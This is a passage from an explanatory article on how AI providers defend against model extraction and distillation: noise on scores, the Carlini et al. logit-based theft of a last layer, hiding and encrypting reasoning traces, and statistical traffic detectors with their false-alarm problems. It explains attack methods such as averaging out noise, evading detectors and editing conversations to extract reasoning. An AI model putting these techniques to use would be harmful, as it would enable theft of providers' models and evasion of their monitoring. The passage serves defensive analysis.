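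Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on models that classify images. For a model that reads handwritten digits, 10,000 queries took an ordinary customer 74 seconds without the puzzles and 84 with them. A copier who sent unrelated photographs needed 21,283 seconds, almost six hours. But a copier with 8,000 real images of digits finished in 67 seconds, compared with 59 without the puzzles, and trained a student that was right 99.5% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher. On a harder set of images, the same method took 163 seconds instead of 132, and the student reached 91.7% against the teacher's 95.6%.

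The defence therefore works mainly against copiers who lack suitable prompts and have to use irrelevant ones. A copier with suitable prompts looks like an ordinary customer and has to do about the same amount of computing. The running total also covers only one account, so a copier can reset it by opening another. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested preventing this by setting the required computing for each query separately, but left the idea for future work. Six hours of computing will also not deter a company that badly wants a copy.

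The method would be hard to apply to a chat model. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) discusses a similar problem with general-purpose models that return numerical descriptions of their inputs instead of sorting them into classes. Customers use such models for so many purposes that almost any query could be legitimate, so the provider has no typical customer to compare others with. People ask chat models about almost any subject, so the problem is at least as hard for them.

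### Adding noise to the scores

Caliber, which Wang and colleagues presented in August 2026, is meant for accounts that a provider suspects but is not sure enough to close. It applies to APIs that return scores showing how strongly the model favours each possible answer. The provider adds random noise to the scores it sends to a suspected account, so that a copier needs more queries to get the same benefit from training on them.

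The difficulty is choosing how much noise to add, since an amount that hardly affects one model can ruin another. Wang and colleagues measure the gap between a model's two highest scores on a set of test questions and take the median gap, *S*. Noise with variance σ² then has an intensity *v* = σ²/*S*², which they can compare across models. As *v* increases, accuracy stays level at first, drops sharply and then flattens out:

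*A*(*v*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + (*v*/*v*₅₀)ᵖ)

Here *A* is accuracy on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for the model without added noise. Accuracy stops declining at *c*, *v*₅₀ is the noise intensity at which half the decline has occurred, and *p* sets the steepness. Once the provider has fitted these constants, it can pick a target accuracy and calculate how much noise to add. On eight language models, the resulting accuracy was within 1.4% of the target on average.

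Wang and colleagues then tried copying a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the teacher. They collected its scores on 12,042 multiple-choice questions, trained three smaller Qwen models on those scores and tested all four models on other questions. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of correct answers when the noise was set to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 95%, 85% or 75% of its normal level.

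| Model | Before copying | No noise | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 7 billion parameters | – | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| Student, 3 billion | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Student, 0.5 billion | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |

With the strongest noise, the two larger students gained nothing from the answers, and the smallest kept a third of its improvement. With the weakest noise, the largest student learned as much as it had without noise. The defence therefore works only when it seriously degrades the service. A customer whom the provider had flagged by mistake would get 53% correct answers instead of 72%. Wang and colleagues consider this gentler than a ban, but a ban might well be better for a customer who did not know about the noise, because it does not produce wrong answers.

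A copier can cancel much of the noise by making more queries. Wang and colleagues proved that reducing the noise on a single input from intensity *v* to a lower intensity *u* takes at least *v*/*u* queries. In a test with images, making 16 times as many queries raised the student's accuracy from 50.0% to 60.4%, almost the 60.5% it would have reached with no defence. When the noise was generated in another way, the student reached only 50.3% with the same number of queries, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined copier could overcome that too, at a higher price. Their proof does not extend to copying as a whole, because a student learns from many inputs and some of the errors cancel out in training.

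Noise and volume limits are more effective together. If an attacker needs 16 queries per question to cancel the noise, a budget of 12,000 queries covers only 750 questions. But this use of noise requires a provider that returns scores. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists Gemini and GPT-4 as giving probabilities for up to 20 possible tokens at each step, and GPT-5 and Claude as giving none. The campaigns against Claude collected text, and Wang and colleagues left free-form text for future work.

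### How few examples are enough

Without noise, training on only 12,042 questions improved the three students by 3.1 to 7.0 percentage points. At the February average of 667 exchanges per account, a copier would need about 18 accounts to collect that many answers. A single account could collect them in a year at 33 a day. Even if each answer were 3,000 tokens long, at $50 per million tokens, the set would cost about $1,800, within two months' allowance on Anthropic's Build tier.

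Smaller collections of answers may be enough. Liu and colleagues saw no clear gain in accuracy beyond 1,000 queries, and the researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only about 5,000 of o1's answers.

However, these students were already competent language models, and in the Caliber experiment they only had to choose among a few answers. The copier also received a score for every option, which is more informative than the letter of one answer. Agents that write software must carry out long sequences of steps, and a few thousand examples may not cover enough of the situations that arise. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges suggest that it was still getting something useful long after the first ten thousand, although some of that volume may have gone into tests and failed experiments. Volume limits can make a collection of that size slower and more expensive, but a copier who wants to improve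 a student at one narrow task may need no more answers than a small business normally buys.

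## Limiting what the interface reveals

Because volume limits do little to stop small-scale copying, providers also restrict what an API accepts and returns, so that each exchange reveals less about the model.

Four features have caused most of the concern. Token probabilities show how strongly the model favoured each candidate for the next token. Prefill lets a customer write the opening words of an answer, which the model then continues. The other two are reasoning traces and an editable conversation history, which lets a customer change the earlier turns that the model reads.

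Honest customers use these features too. A developer might use probabilities to pick out doubtful answers for a person to check, or prefill to make every answer start in a format that another program can read. Many programs edit the history to shorten long conversations.

### Recovering the last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used token probabilities to recover the last-layer weights of two commercial OpenAI models for less than $20.

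A language model produces its scores for the next token in two stages. It first condenses the text so far, *p*, into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector *g*(*p*). It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix *W*, the last layer, which has a row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W* · *g*(*p*)

The result, *z*, contains one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. The biggest of Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers.

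Imagine a tiny model with four tokens, A to D, and a hidden vector of two numbers. The rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might produce these scores:

| Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A customer who sees only the scores can work out that the third list is twice the first minus the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The table therefore has rank 2 however many rows the customer adds, and this rank is the model's hidden width, *h*.

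The scores also reveal something about *W*, since C always equals A plus B and D always equals twice A minus B. But they cannot determine *W* completely, because the scores would stay the same if the provider doubled every number in *W* and halved every hidden vector. The customer therefore recovers the last layer only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

The method works the same way on real models. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a nominal width of 768, the method gave 757, and they found that the model uses only that many dimensions.

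No commercial API was known to return the full list of token scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these features revealed enough to reconstruct the full list. OpenAI permitted tests on five models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
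|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The APIs for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness. The low prices make the method look a little easier than it is, because it needs many tiny queries, up to 40 million for babbage's last layer. Sending them at one request per second would take 15 months, so rate limits could have been a real obstacle.

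### Why the method stops at one layer

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, it would contain about 262 million parameters (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. The layers beneath it apply nonlinear operations, so their outputs do not combine as simply as the scores do. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to those layers, and no immediate practical use for the stolen one. The width was probably the more interesting discovery because it roughly indicates a model's total size, which providers often keep secret.

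Later work has refined the result but revealed little about the layers below the last one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the shape formed by the scores narrows down the unknown change of coordinates. It also finds that the scores can reveal whether a layer just below the last one compresses its information into fewer dimensions than the width suggests. A copier would then know more about the model's design but would not have that layer's weights.

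### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either blocking the method or making it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other defences, banning the use of probabilities and score adjustments in the same request, which would make the method about ten times as expensive. Replacing the adjustments with a list of forbidden tokens would stop it, but customers could no longer use adjustments to steer the model's style or format. A provider could also add spurious dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

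Many providers have since restricted access to probabilities, and GPT-5 and Claude return none. This also removes a richer source of training data, which matters more for ordinary distillation than the last layer does.

Providers have also reduced what customers can send. According to Libon and colleagues, Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it. They found that prefill alone could change the verdict on whether a defence works, so removing it may make a provider's other defences more effective. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that the newer Claude models also reject changes to the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Carlini and colleagues had warned that such settings could leak scores too. The restriction prevents this, whether or not that was Anthropic's reason for it.

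### Showing, summarising and encrypting reasoning

Probabilities were the main worry in 2024, but by 2026 copiers were more interested in reasoning traces. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces late in its campaign.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the trace instead. A separate model writes the summary. On newer models, the API omits even the summary unless the customer requests it. This does little to prevent copying, because a copier can request it too. Anthropic recommends omitting the summary mainly because answers then start to arrive sooner.

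OpenAI also hides the original trace. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, from the time of the o3 and o4-mini models, gave safety as the reason for showing only summaries. The exception is the openly released gpt-oss. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, also from OpenAI, describes how to display that model's full reasoning and says the models OpenAI hosts will not offer this "for the time being". Google's API returns summaries of Gemini's reasoning. Since Gemini 3, released in November 2025, it has also required developers to send back an encrypted "thought signature" in some conversations that involve tools.

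A model does better on a long task if it can build on its earlier reasoning, but the provider may not be storing the conversation, sometimes because the customer has forbidden it. If the provider sends the reasoning encrypted instead of withholding it, the customer's program can keep it between turns without being able to read it. OpenAI does this for customers who do not let it store their data, and only models from the same family can use the reasoning later.

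Encryption alone had proved insufficient, because copiers found ways to obtain readable reasoning without breaking it.

### Preserved thinking

In August 2026 Anthropic began tying each piece of encrypted reasoning (a "thinking block") to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic's customer help page *Preserved thinking*, copiers commonly altered earlier turns of a conversation to extract the reasoning.

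Suppose a developer's agent is repairing an online shop. On the first turn, Claude reasons about the fault and asks to open a file, and the API returns this request along with an encrypted block. The developer's program opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends everything back, including the block. The API then checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all the earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If they match, Claude can use its previous reasoning. If the program has reworded the instructions, the API returns an error.

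Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead. The request then goes through, Claude answers without that reasoning, and the response lists what the API dropped. A change affects every block after it, so editing the fourth message of a long conversation leaves the reasoning before that message usable and invalidates the rest.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account. Older accounts remain exempt on several capable models and are probably more valuable to copiers as a result.

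Under a second rule, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Accounts in the same parent organisation count as linked. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it without returning an error. Anthropic wants the rule to stop copiers from moving their collected conversations to new accounts after it bans the old ones. The rule should also inconvenience proxy networks, since a conversation that switches between unrelated accounts loses its reasoning at each switch.

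Anthropic also lets only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 read the reasoning blocks that those two models produce, so a copier cannot pass the blocks to an older model with weaker safeguards.

### Adjustments for honest developers

Many ordinary programs edit earlier turns, most often for compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Others insert reminders for the model or change its tools halfway through a task. Anthropic now offers its own compaction and ways to add instructions or tools without changing earlier messages. OpenRouter, a reseller, tells developers that the simplest form of compaction, a single summary followed by the user's new message, never fails the check, but that methods that keep some recent turns can fail it.

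Removing private information is more awkward. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* tells programmers who delete a password or personal data from a conversation to also delete every thinking block after the place where it first appeared. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning, and the programmer may have to pay for Claude to redo it. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

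### How much protection hidden reasoning gives

Anthropic announced in October that its defences had cut the data that copiers collected by 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so a copier who gets a hundredth of the reasoning may still collect just as many final answers. The figure also covers all of Anthropic's new measures together, including those that detect extraction attempts, so the contribution of preserved thinking is unclear. Anthropic called the evidence early.

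OpenAI introduced a similar check, which it described in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed. The software developer O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same chance, a copier would need 500 tries on average to succeed, instead of about two. In practice, copiers would look for an approach that works and repeat it, so the average may make the newer model look safer than it is.

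Both companies found that students learn more from full traces than from summaries. In Anthropic's test, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* by the Chinese financial journalist 许. A student trained on summaries solved 71.8%, which is substantially worse because it failed on about 44% more problems. Calculating how much the summaries reduced the benefit of copying would also require the student's score before it was trained on any of Claude's work.

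Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, measured students before and after training. They trained a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on the actions of a larger one, without its reasoning, and used AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 18%, and reached 35% when they added short summaries of the teacher's reasoning. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, using only its visible output and the reasoning summaries from its API, the same student reached 48% on AppWorld, up from 7%. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 28% of the problems, compared with 3% before training.

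The summaries in the first experiment added more than the actions had. Withholding the summaries would therefore protect a model considerably better than providing them, but copiers would still see the actions, which an agent has to reveal to do its work.

### What users and researchers lose

Customers pay for reasoning they cannot read. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge for the hidden tokens as output, and OpenAI tells customers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands per answer. At Fable's price of $50 per million, 20,000 hidden tokens would cost a dollar, and the customer cannot judge whether they were well used.

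O'Shei argues that companies running autonomous agents need to see the agents' reasoning for safety, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a fault may go unnoticed until the agent has done something destructive. Summaries ought to catch many such faults, since a plan to delete a database will usually be among the main points of an agent's reasoning. They are less useful for spotting an odd aside, such as a remark that the task looks like a test, because a summarising model might reasonably leave it out.

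Summaries have also been unreliable. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers complained of not getting summaries they had requested. A reply on the company's behalf confirmed that o3 sometimes omitted them, particularly when the request included tools, and that customers had to verify their organisation to get any. OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5. Because agents rely on tools, customers were least able to depend on summaries when running agents, which they most needed to monitor.

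Users cannot reliably get the model's reasoning by asking for it instead. Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse to include their internal reasoning in an answer, and an honest user trying to understand a mistake could easily ask for it.

Hiding reasoning traces probably does the most harm to outside researchers who study whether a model's reasoning reveals deception or matches its later actions. They need the exact words, and a summary by another model adds errors they cannot measure. They can study gpt-oss and other open models instead, but their findings may not hold for the strongest closed ones. The providers' staff can still read the full traces, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to report.

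Providers could make an exception for vetted researchers, who can sign contracts and work through accounts tied to their institutions. Most studies would need thousands of traces, far fewer than the campaigns against Claude collected, but if those traces leaked, they could still help someone copy the model.

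## Detecting extraction in the traffic

Copiers can still collect a model's final answers when its reasoning is hidden, so providers also watch their traffic for customers who seem to be gathering training data. If providers notice early enough, they can intervene before the copier has collected much.

A provider sees each prompt, when it arrived and which account sent it. It also has payment details and network data such as IP addresses. It has to infer from this data why customers want the answers. A single prompt is rarely enough, because a student, a software company and someone copying the model might all ask it to fix the same faulty function.

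The provider also has to decide whether a detector should examine single accounts, groups of accounts that seem to belong together, or windows of traffic, meaning batches of queries from any number of customers. An alarm about one account is the easiest to act on, but in a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, each may look harmless. Examining a window can reveal that somebody is copying the model without identifying who is doing it.

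### Distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described one of the first general detectors in *PRADA* (2018) and tested it on image classifiers. Copiers often had few real images, so they generated artificial ones. The distances between these artificial images were unnaturally regular, whereas the distances between an ordinary customer's images roughly followed a normal (bell-curve) distribution.

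Suppose a customer sends an image that the model classifies as a 7. PRADA finds the closest of the customer's earlier 7s that it has kept, and adds the distance between the two images to a list, *D*. It keeps the new image for later comparisons only if that distance is large enough, which saves memory by leaving out near-duplicates. Once *D* contains more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the rest:

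*W* = (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*d*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²

Here *d*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest distance, *d̄* is the average distance, and the constants *a*ᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution and falls as they depart from it. PRADA raises an alarm when *W* drops below a threshold the provider chooses.

With the threshold at 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms on a model that reads handwritten digits. It detected two copying methods after 120 and 130 of the 1,600 queries each would have made, and a slower one after 5,560 of 10,000. On a model that reads traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 avoided false alarms but missed one of four copying methods. A threshold of 0.94 detected all four but also raised many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car. The car legitimately sent 30 pictures of each sign as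 it approached, which produced an unusual pattern of distances between queries.

A copier who knew exactly how PRADA worked could avoid it by sending an estimated three to ten extra queries for every useful one. Some copiers would not need the extra queries, because *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to several other copying methods, including one that uses existing photographs. This weakness is common. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *MISLEADER* that most defences assume a copier's queries look different from the data the model was built to handle.

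### Counting similar queries

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, looks for accounts that send too many similar queries. Its encoder, a neural network, turns each query into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar queries are close together. SEAT then counts how many pairs of an account's queries are closer than a set limit.

In their original tests on 13 sets of images, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts, and copiers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. These figures come from a summary by Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, who also adapted SEAT to text. For a window of *n* queries, their version calculates the share of pairs whose similarity exceeds a cutoff *c*:

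*R* = (number of pairs more similar than *c*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

*c* is set so that 1% of pairs of queries in ordinary traffic would count as similar. A window of 1,500 queries contains 1,124,250 pairs, so about 11,200 of them should normally be similar. The detector raises an alarm if the share is far from 1%.

On text, too few similar pairs of queries were as suspicious as too many. Honest customers often repeat themselves, while a copier may want to cover a subject as widely as possible. When Liu, Guo and Dong flagged only windows with too many similar pairs, the detector caught 34% of windows containing extraction queries, averaged over different proportions of those queries. Flagging both kinds of window raised this to 78%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 7% to 13%.

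### Comparing new traffic with old

Without such adaptations, neither older detector was much use on text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest query streams and 49.0% of extraction streams, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest streams and 15.0% of extraction streams.

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong proposed in June 2026 asks whether a window of traffic, taken as a whole, resembles the provider's past traffic. It first converts every query into an embedding. It then compares the two sets of embeddings by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistical measure of how much two samples differ:

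MMD² = Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) / *m*(*m* − 1) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / *n*(*n* − 1) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / *mn*

The *x*s are *m* past queries, the *y*s are the *n* queries in the new window, and *k* measures similarity, from 1 for identical embeddings down towards 0 for distant ones. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the third is twice the average similarity between them. If, for example, the average similarity is 0.30 among past queries, 0.42 among queries in the window, and 0.28 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.30 + 0.42 − 0.56 = 0.16. If the window were ordinary traffic, all three averages would be about 0.30 and MMD² would be near zero.

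The detector measures the discrepancy between the two batches in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. It then compares each new window with 20 batches of past traffic and raises an alarm if the average discrepancy exceeds the threshold. The provider needs no examples of extraction.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 combinations of extraction queries and normal queries. In one, the extraction queries asked about medicine, and the normal ones were medical questions from real ChatGPT conversations. In others, the extraction queries came from Wikipedia text and the normal ones were film reviews or news stories. The table gives the percentage of 1,500-query windows that each detector flagged, depending on how many of the queries in the window were for extraction.

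| Detector | None (false alarms) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

Small proportions of extraction queries are hard to detect because, under the formula, the expected MMD² falls with the square of their share. If they make up a share *ρ* of the window, it is *ρ*² times its value for a window of only extraction queries. In the invented case, 0.16 shrinks to 0.0016 at 10% and 0.0004 at 5%, where random variation can easily hide it. Larger windows reduce the variation. On five of the combinations, with 5% extraction queries, the detector caught 1.2% of windows of 100 queries and 74.4% of windows of 1,500. Windows made up entirely of extraction queries were easy to detect at every size tested.

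An account used only for extraction might therefore stand out by itself, even at the February average of 667 exchanges. To detect extraction mixed with ordinary use, a provider would have to pool traffic from several accounts. If the pooled traffic triggered an alarm, the provider would still have to work out which accounts caused it.

About 5% of ordinary comparisons exceed a threshold set at the 95th percentile, but the false-alarm rate was only 0.3% because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than a single one. With only one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%.

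A bigger limitation is that the windows of honest traffic came from the same collections as the past traffic, so a window of film reviews was compared with other film reviews. On a commercial chat model, a hospital that asks only about drug doses would look very unlike average traffic, and the detector could not distinguish it from a customer copying the model.

The past traffic used as a reference must also be free of extraction queries. False alarms jumped to 62.7% when 5% of the reference queries came from extraction, and to 93.9% when 10% did. A provider that has already overlooked a large campaign could therefore have a detector that mostly flags honest customers. On one task, Liu, Guo and Dong also tested copiers who had adapted to the detector. Its success rate against windows with 5% extraction queries fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the copier's student model also fell,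 from 76.4% to 67.4%.

### What observing queries cannot guarantee

Better statistics could improve these detectors, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can guarantee. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) considers defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a customer's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers before they can reverse-engineer the model.

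A defence with both properties could make a model provably safe. To avoid an alarm, a copier would have to send the kinds of queries that ordinary customers send, and would fail if the model were too hard to learn from those alone. But Karchmer proved that, if a common assumption in cryptography is true, no efficient defence that meets a basic version of completeness can be sound for models that a reasonably small decision tree can compute. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input.)

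The assumption concerns a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Somebody chooses a secret string of bits, such as 1011, and publishes many random strings of the same length. Each comes with an extra bit, which is 1 if the string and the secret both have a 1 in an odd number of places, and 0 otherwise. For 1101 the bit would be 0, because both strings have a 1 in the first and last places. Simple algebra soon reveals the secret if all the extra bits are correct, but if a fraction of them are wrong at random, nobody knows a fast method for long strings. The assumption is that none exists.

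The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which studies how to learn something through an untrusted intermediary who sees every query. A provider running a detector is in the intermediary's position. Under the assumption, some ways of extracting these models evade every efficient detector of this type.

A neural network can imitate a small decision tree, so the theorem also rules out an efficient detector that is guaranteed to protect every neural network while leaving honest customers alone. But real copiers may not use covert queries, and the theorem does not give the cost of using them against a large language model. Karchmer extended the covert method to a wider range of input distributions, but only for even simpler models and only where the parts of an input vary independently, whereas the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. The theorem also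 covers only what a provider can learn from the queries, so it does not rule out detection based on payment records or network addresses.

A copier of a language model may not need unusual queries. The multiple-choice questions in the Caliber experiment were normal, and the students still learned from the teacher's scores for them. So even if a detector forced every customer to behave normally, a copier could still collect useful answers. In a benchmark from October 2026, natural-looking extraction queries were also hard to separate from honest ones.

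### What providers look for

Providers examine prompts alongside account information and sometimes technical indicators shared by other companies. In February Anthropic said it had built several classifiers to separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, along with systems for "behavioral fingerprinting". These systems profile how an account acts, which can help a provider recognise the same operator elsewhere. Some of Anthropic's tools look for prompts that get Claude to write out its reasoning in a form suitable for training. Anthropic did not say what its fingerprints contain or how often its detectors were wrong.

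Anthropic gave an example of the kind of prompt it had seen, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest users might ask for the same thing. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability. It looks for a large volume of requests in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and content that would be especially valuable for training.

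An insurer that uses one template to sort 50,000 claims would fit the first two descriptions. The third is more useful for detecting extraction because it would exclude the insurer, since a student model would learn little about reasoning from claim forms. But a tutoring company would still fit the third, even though it has good reason to ask for thousands of fully worked solutions.

Links between accounts provide further evidence. Anthropic took the shared payment methods and synchronised traffic of DeepSeek's accounts as a sign that somebody was dividing one job among them. The queries themselves may also connect accounts, even those that share no card or address. *FDINet* (2023) measures how far queries depart from a model's training data and reports that queries generated by the same extraction strategy depart in similar ways.

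Not all linked accounts belong to copiers, though. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the customers of Chinese proxy networks include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. A provider that counted all their traffic as extraction would overstate the size of a campaign.

### Why most alarms may be false

Extraction is presumably rare among a large provider's customers, so even a good detector's alarms are unreliable. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts are extracting, and its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It would then flag 95 extracting accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

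The detector finds 95 copiers. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest accounts, so only 95 of the 10,094 flagged accounts, or 0.94%, are guilty. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are extracting, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of flagged accounts that are guilty = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would flag about 100 honest accounts along with the 95 copiers, so 49% of the flagged accounts would belong to copiers.

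Such a low false-alarm rate is hard to verify. Even if a provider ran the detector on 30,000 accounts it knew to be honest and got no false alarms, it could be only about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. Liu, Guo and Dong used 2,100 ordinary windows, so their false-alarm rate of 0.3% corresponds to about six false alarms.

The provider also has to calculate the false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period. If it tests every account weekly, and each test has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, about 5,200 of every million honest accounts will be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably trigger many of the alarms, so fewer accounts would be flagged, but those customers would be flagged repeatedly.

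A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but usually lets more copiers through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al., 2023) derives upper bounds on detection rates for a related type of query monitoring. In the MMD experiments, moving the threshold from the 90th to the 95th percentile reduced false alarms from 1.6% to zero on five of the combinations. It also lowered the detection rate for windows with 5% extraction queries from 83.6% to 74.4%.

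Providers can do much better by narrowing down the accounts they test. Suppose that 1 in 10 accounts sharing a payment card with a known copier is also extracting. The detector with the 1% false-alarm rate would then be right about 91% of the accounts it flagged in that group, provided it errs no more often there than elsewhere. It might err more often in a proxy network, because one account may mix requests from several customers.

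### Bans, appeals and evidence

If the provider in the example automatically banned every flagged account, a 1% false-positive rate would mean banning about 105 honest customers for each copier. Even a 0.01% rate would mean banning about one. A ban could cut an honest business off from a service that its own product depends on, whereas a copier would usually have other accounts.

Automatic responses should therefore be easy to reverse. A provider might slow an account down or ask for verification while someone investigates the alarm. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend conservative thresholds, human review before any enforcement, and a clear way to appeal.

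Human review is realistic only if there are few enough flagged accounts. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing 10,094 accounts would take more than 2,500 hours, which is over a year's work for one person. Reviewing the 195 accounts flagged at the lower rate would take about 49 hours.

An appeal can correct a mistake if the customer can supply information the detector lacked. The tutoring company could show the reviewer its product and explain why it needs worked solutions. To do so, it has to know roughly what it is suspected of, but a provider may be reluctant to tell it because the explanation would also help copiers. The provider could still name the general concern, such as large numbers of similar requests for worked solutions, without disclosing the threshold or the other signals.

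A detector's alarm is also weak evidence against a particular company. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant must show that an allegation is more likely true than not. The request metadata that led Anthropic to particular researchers is, if genuine, much stronger evidence than any statistical score.

A provider needs records to support such a case or answer an appeal, but those records include the prompts of honest customers. Liu, Guo and Dong advise providers to collect as little as possible and to limit access and storage time. A provider that deletes prompts after a month protects its customers' privacy but may have little evidence left if a customer later disputes a ban.

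## Altering answers so that they teach less

Detectors leave a provider with many accounts it can neither clear nor confidently ban. Instead of banning accounts, the provider could alter its answers, for suspected copiers or for all users, so that they stay useful to a reader but make poor training material.

Altering answers might work because people and student models use them differently. Someone who asks how much paint to buy mainly wants the right number. A student model in supervised fine-tuning learns to reproduce every token, including the working, so faults in the working can harm it even when the final number is correct. But working that helps a person understand an answer usually helps a student model too, and it is not clear how far a provider can make the working less useful for training without also making it less useful to people.

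### Antidistillation sampling

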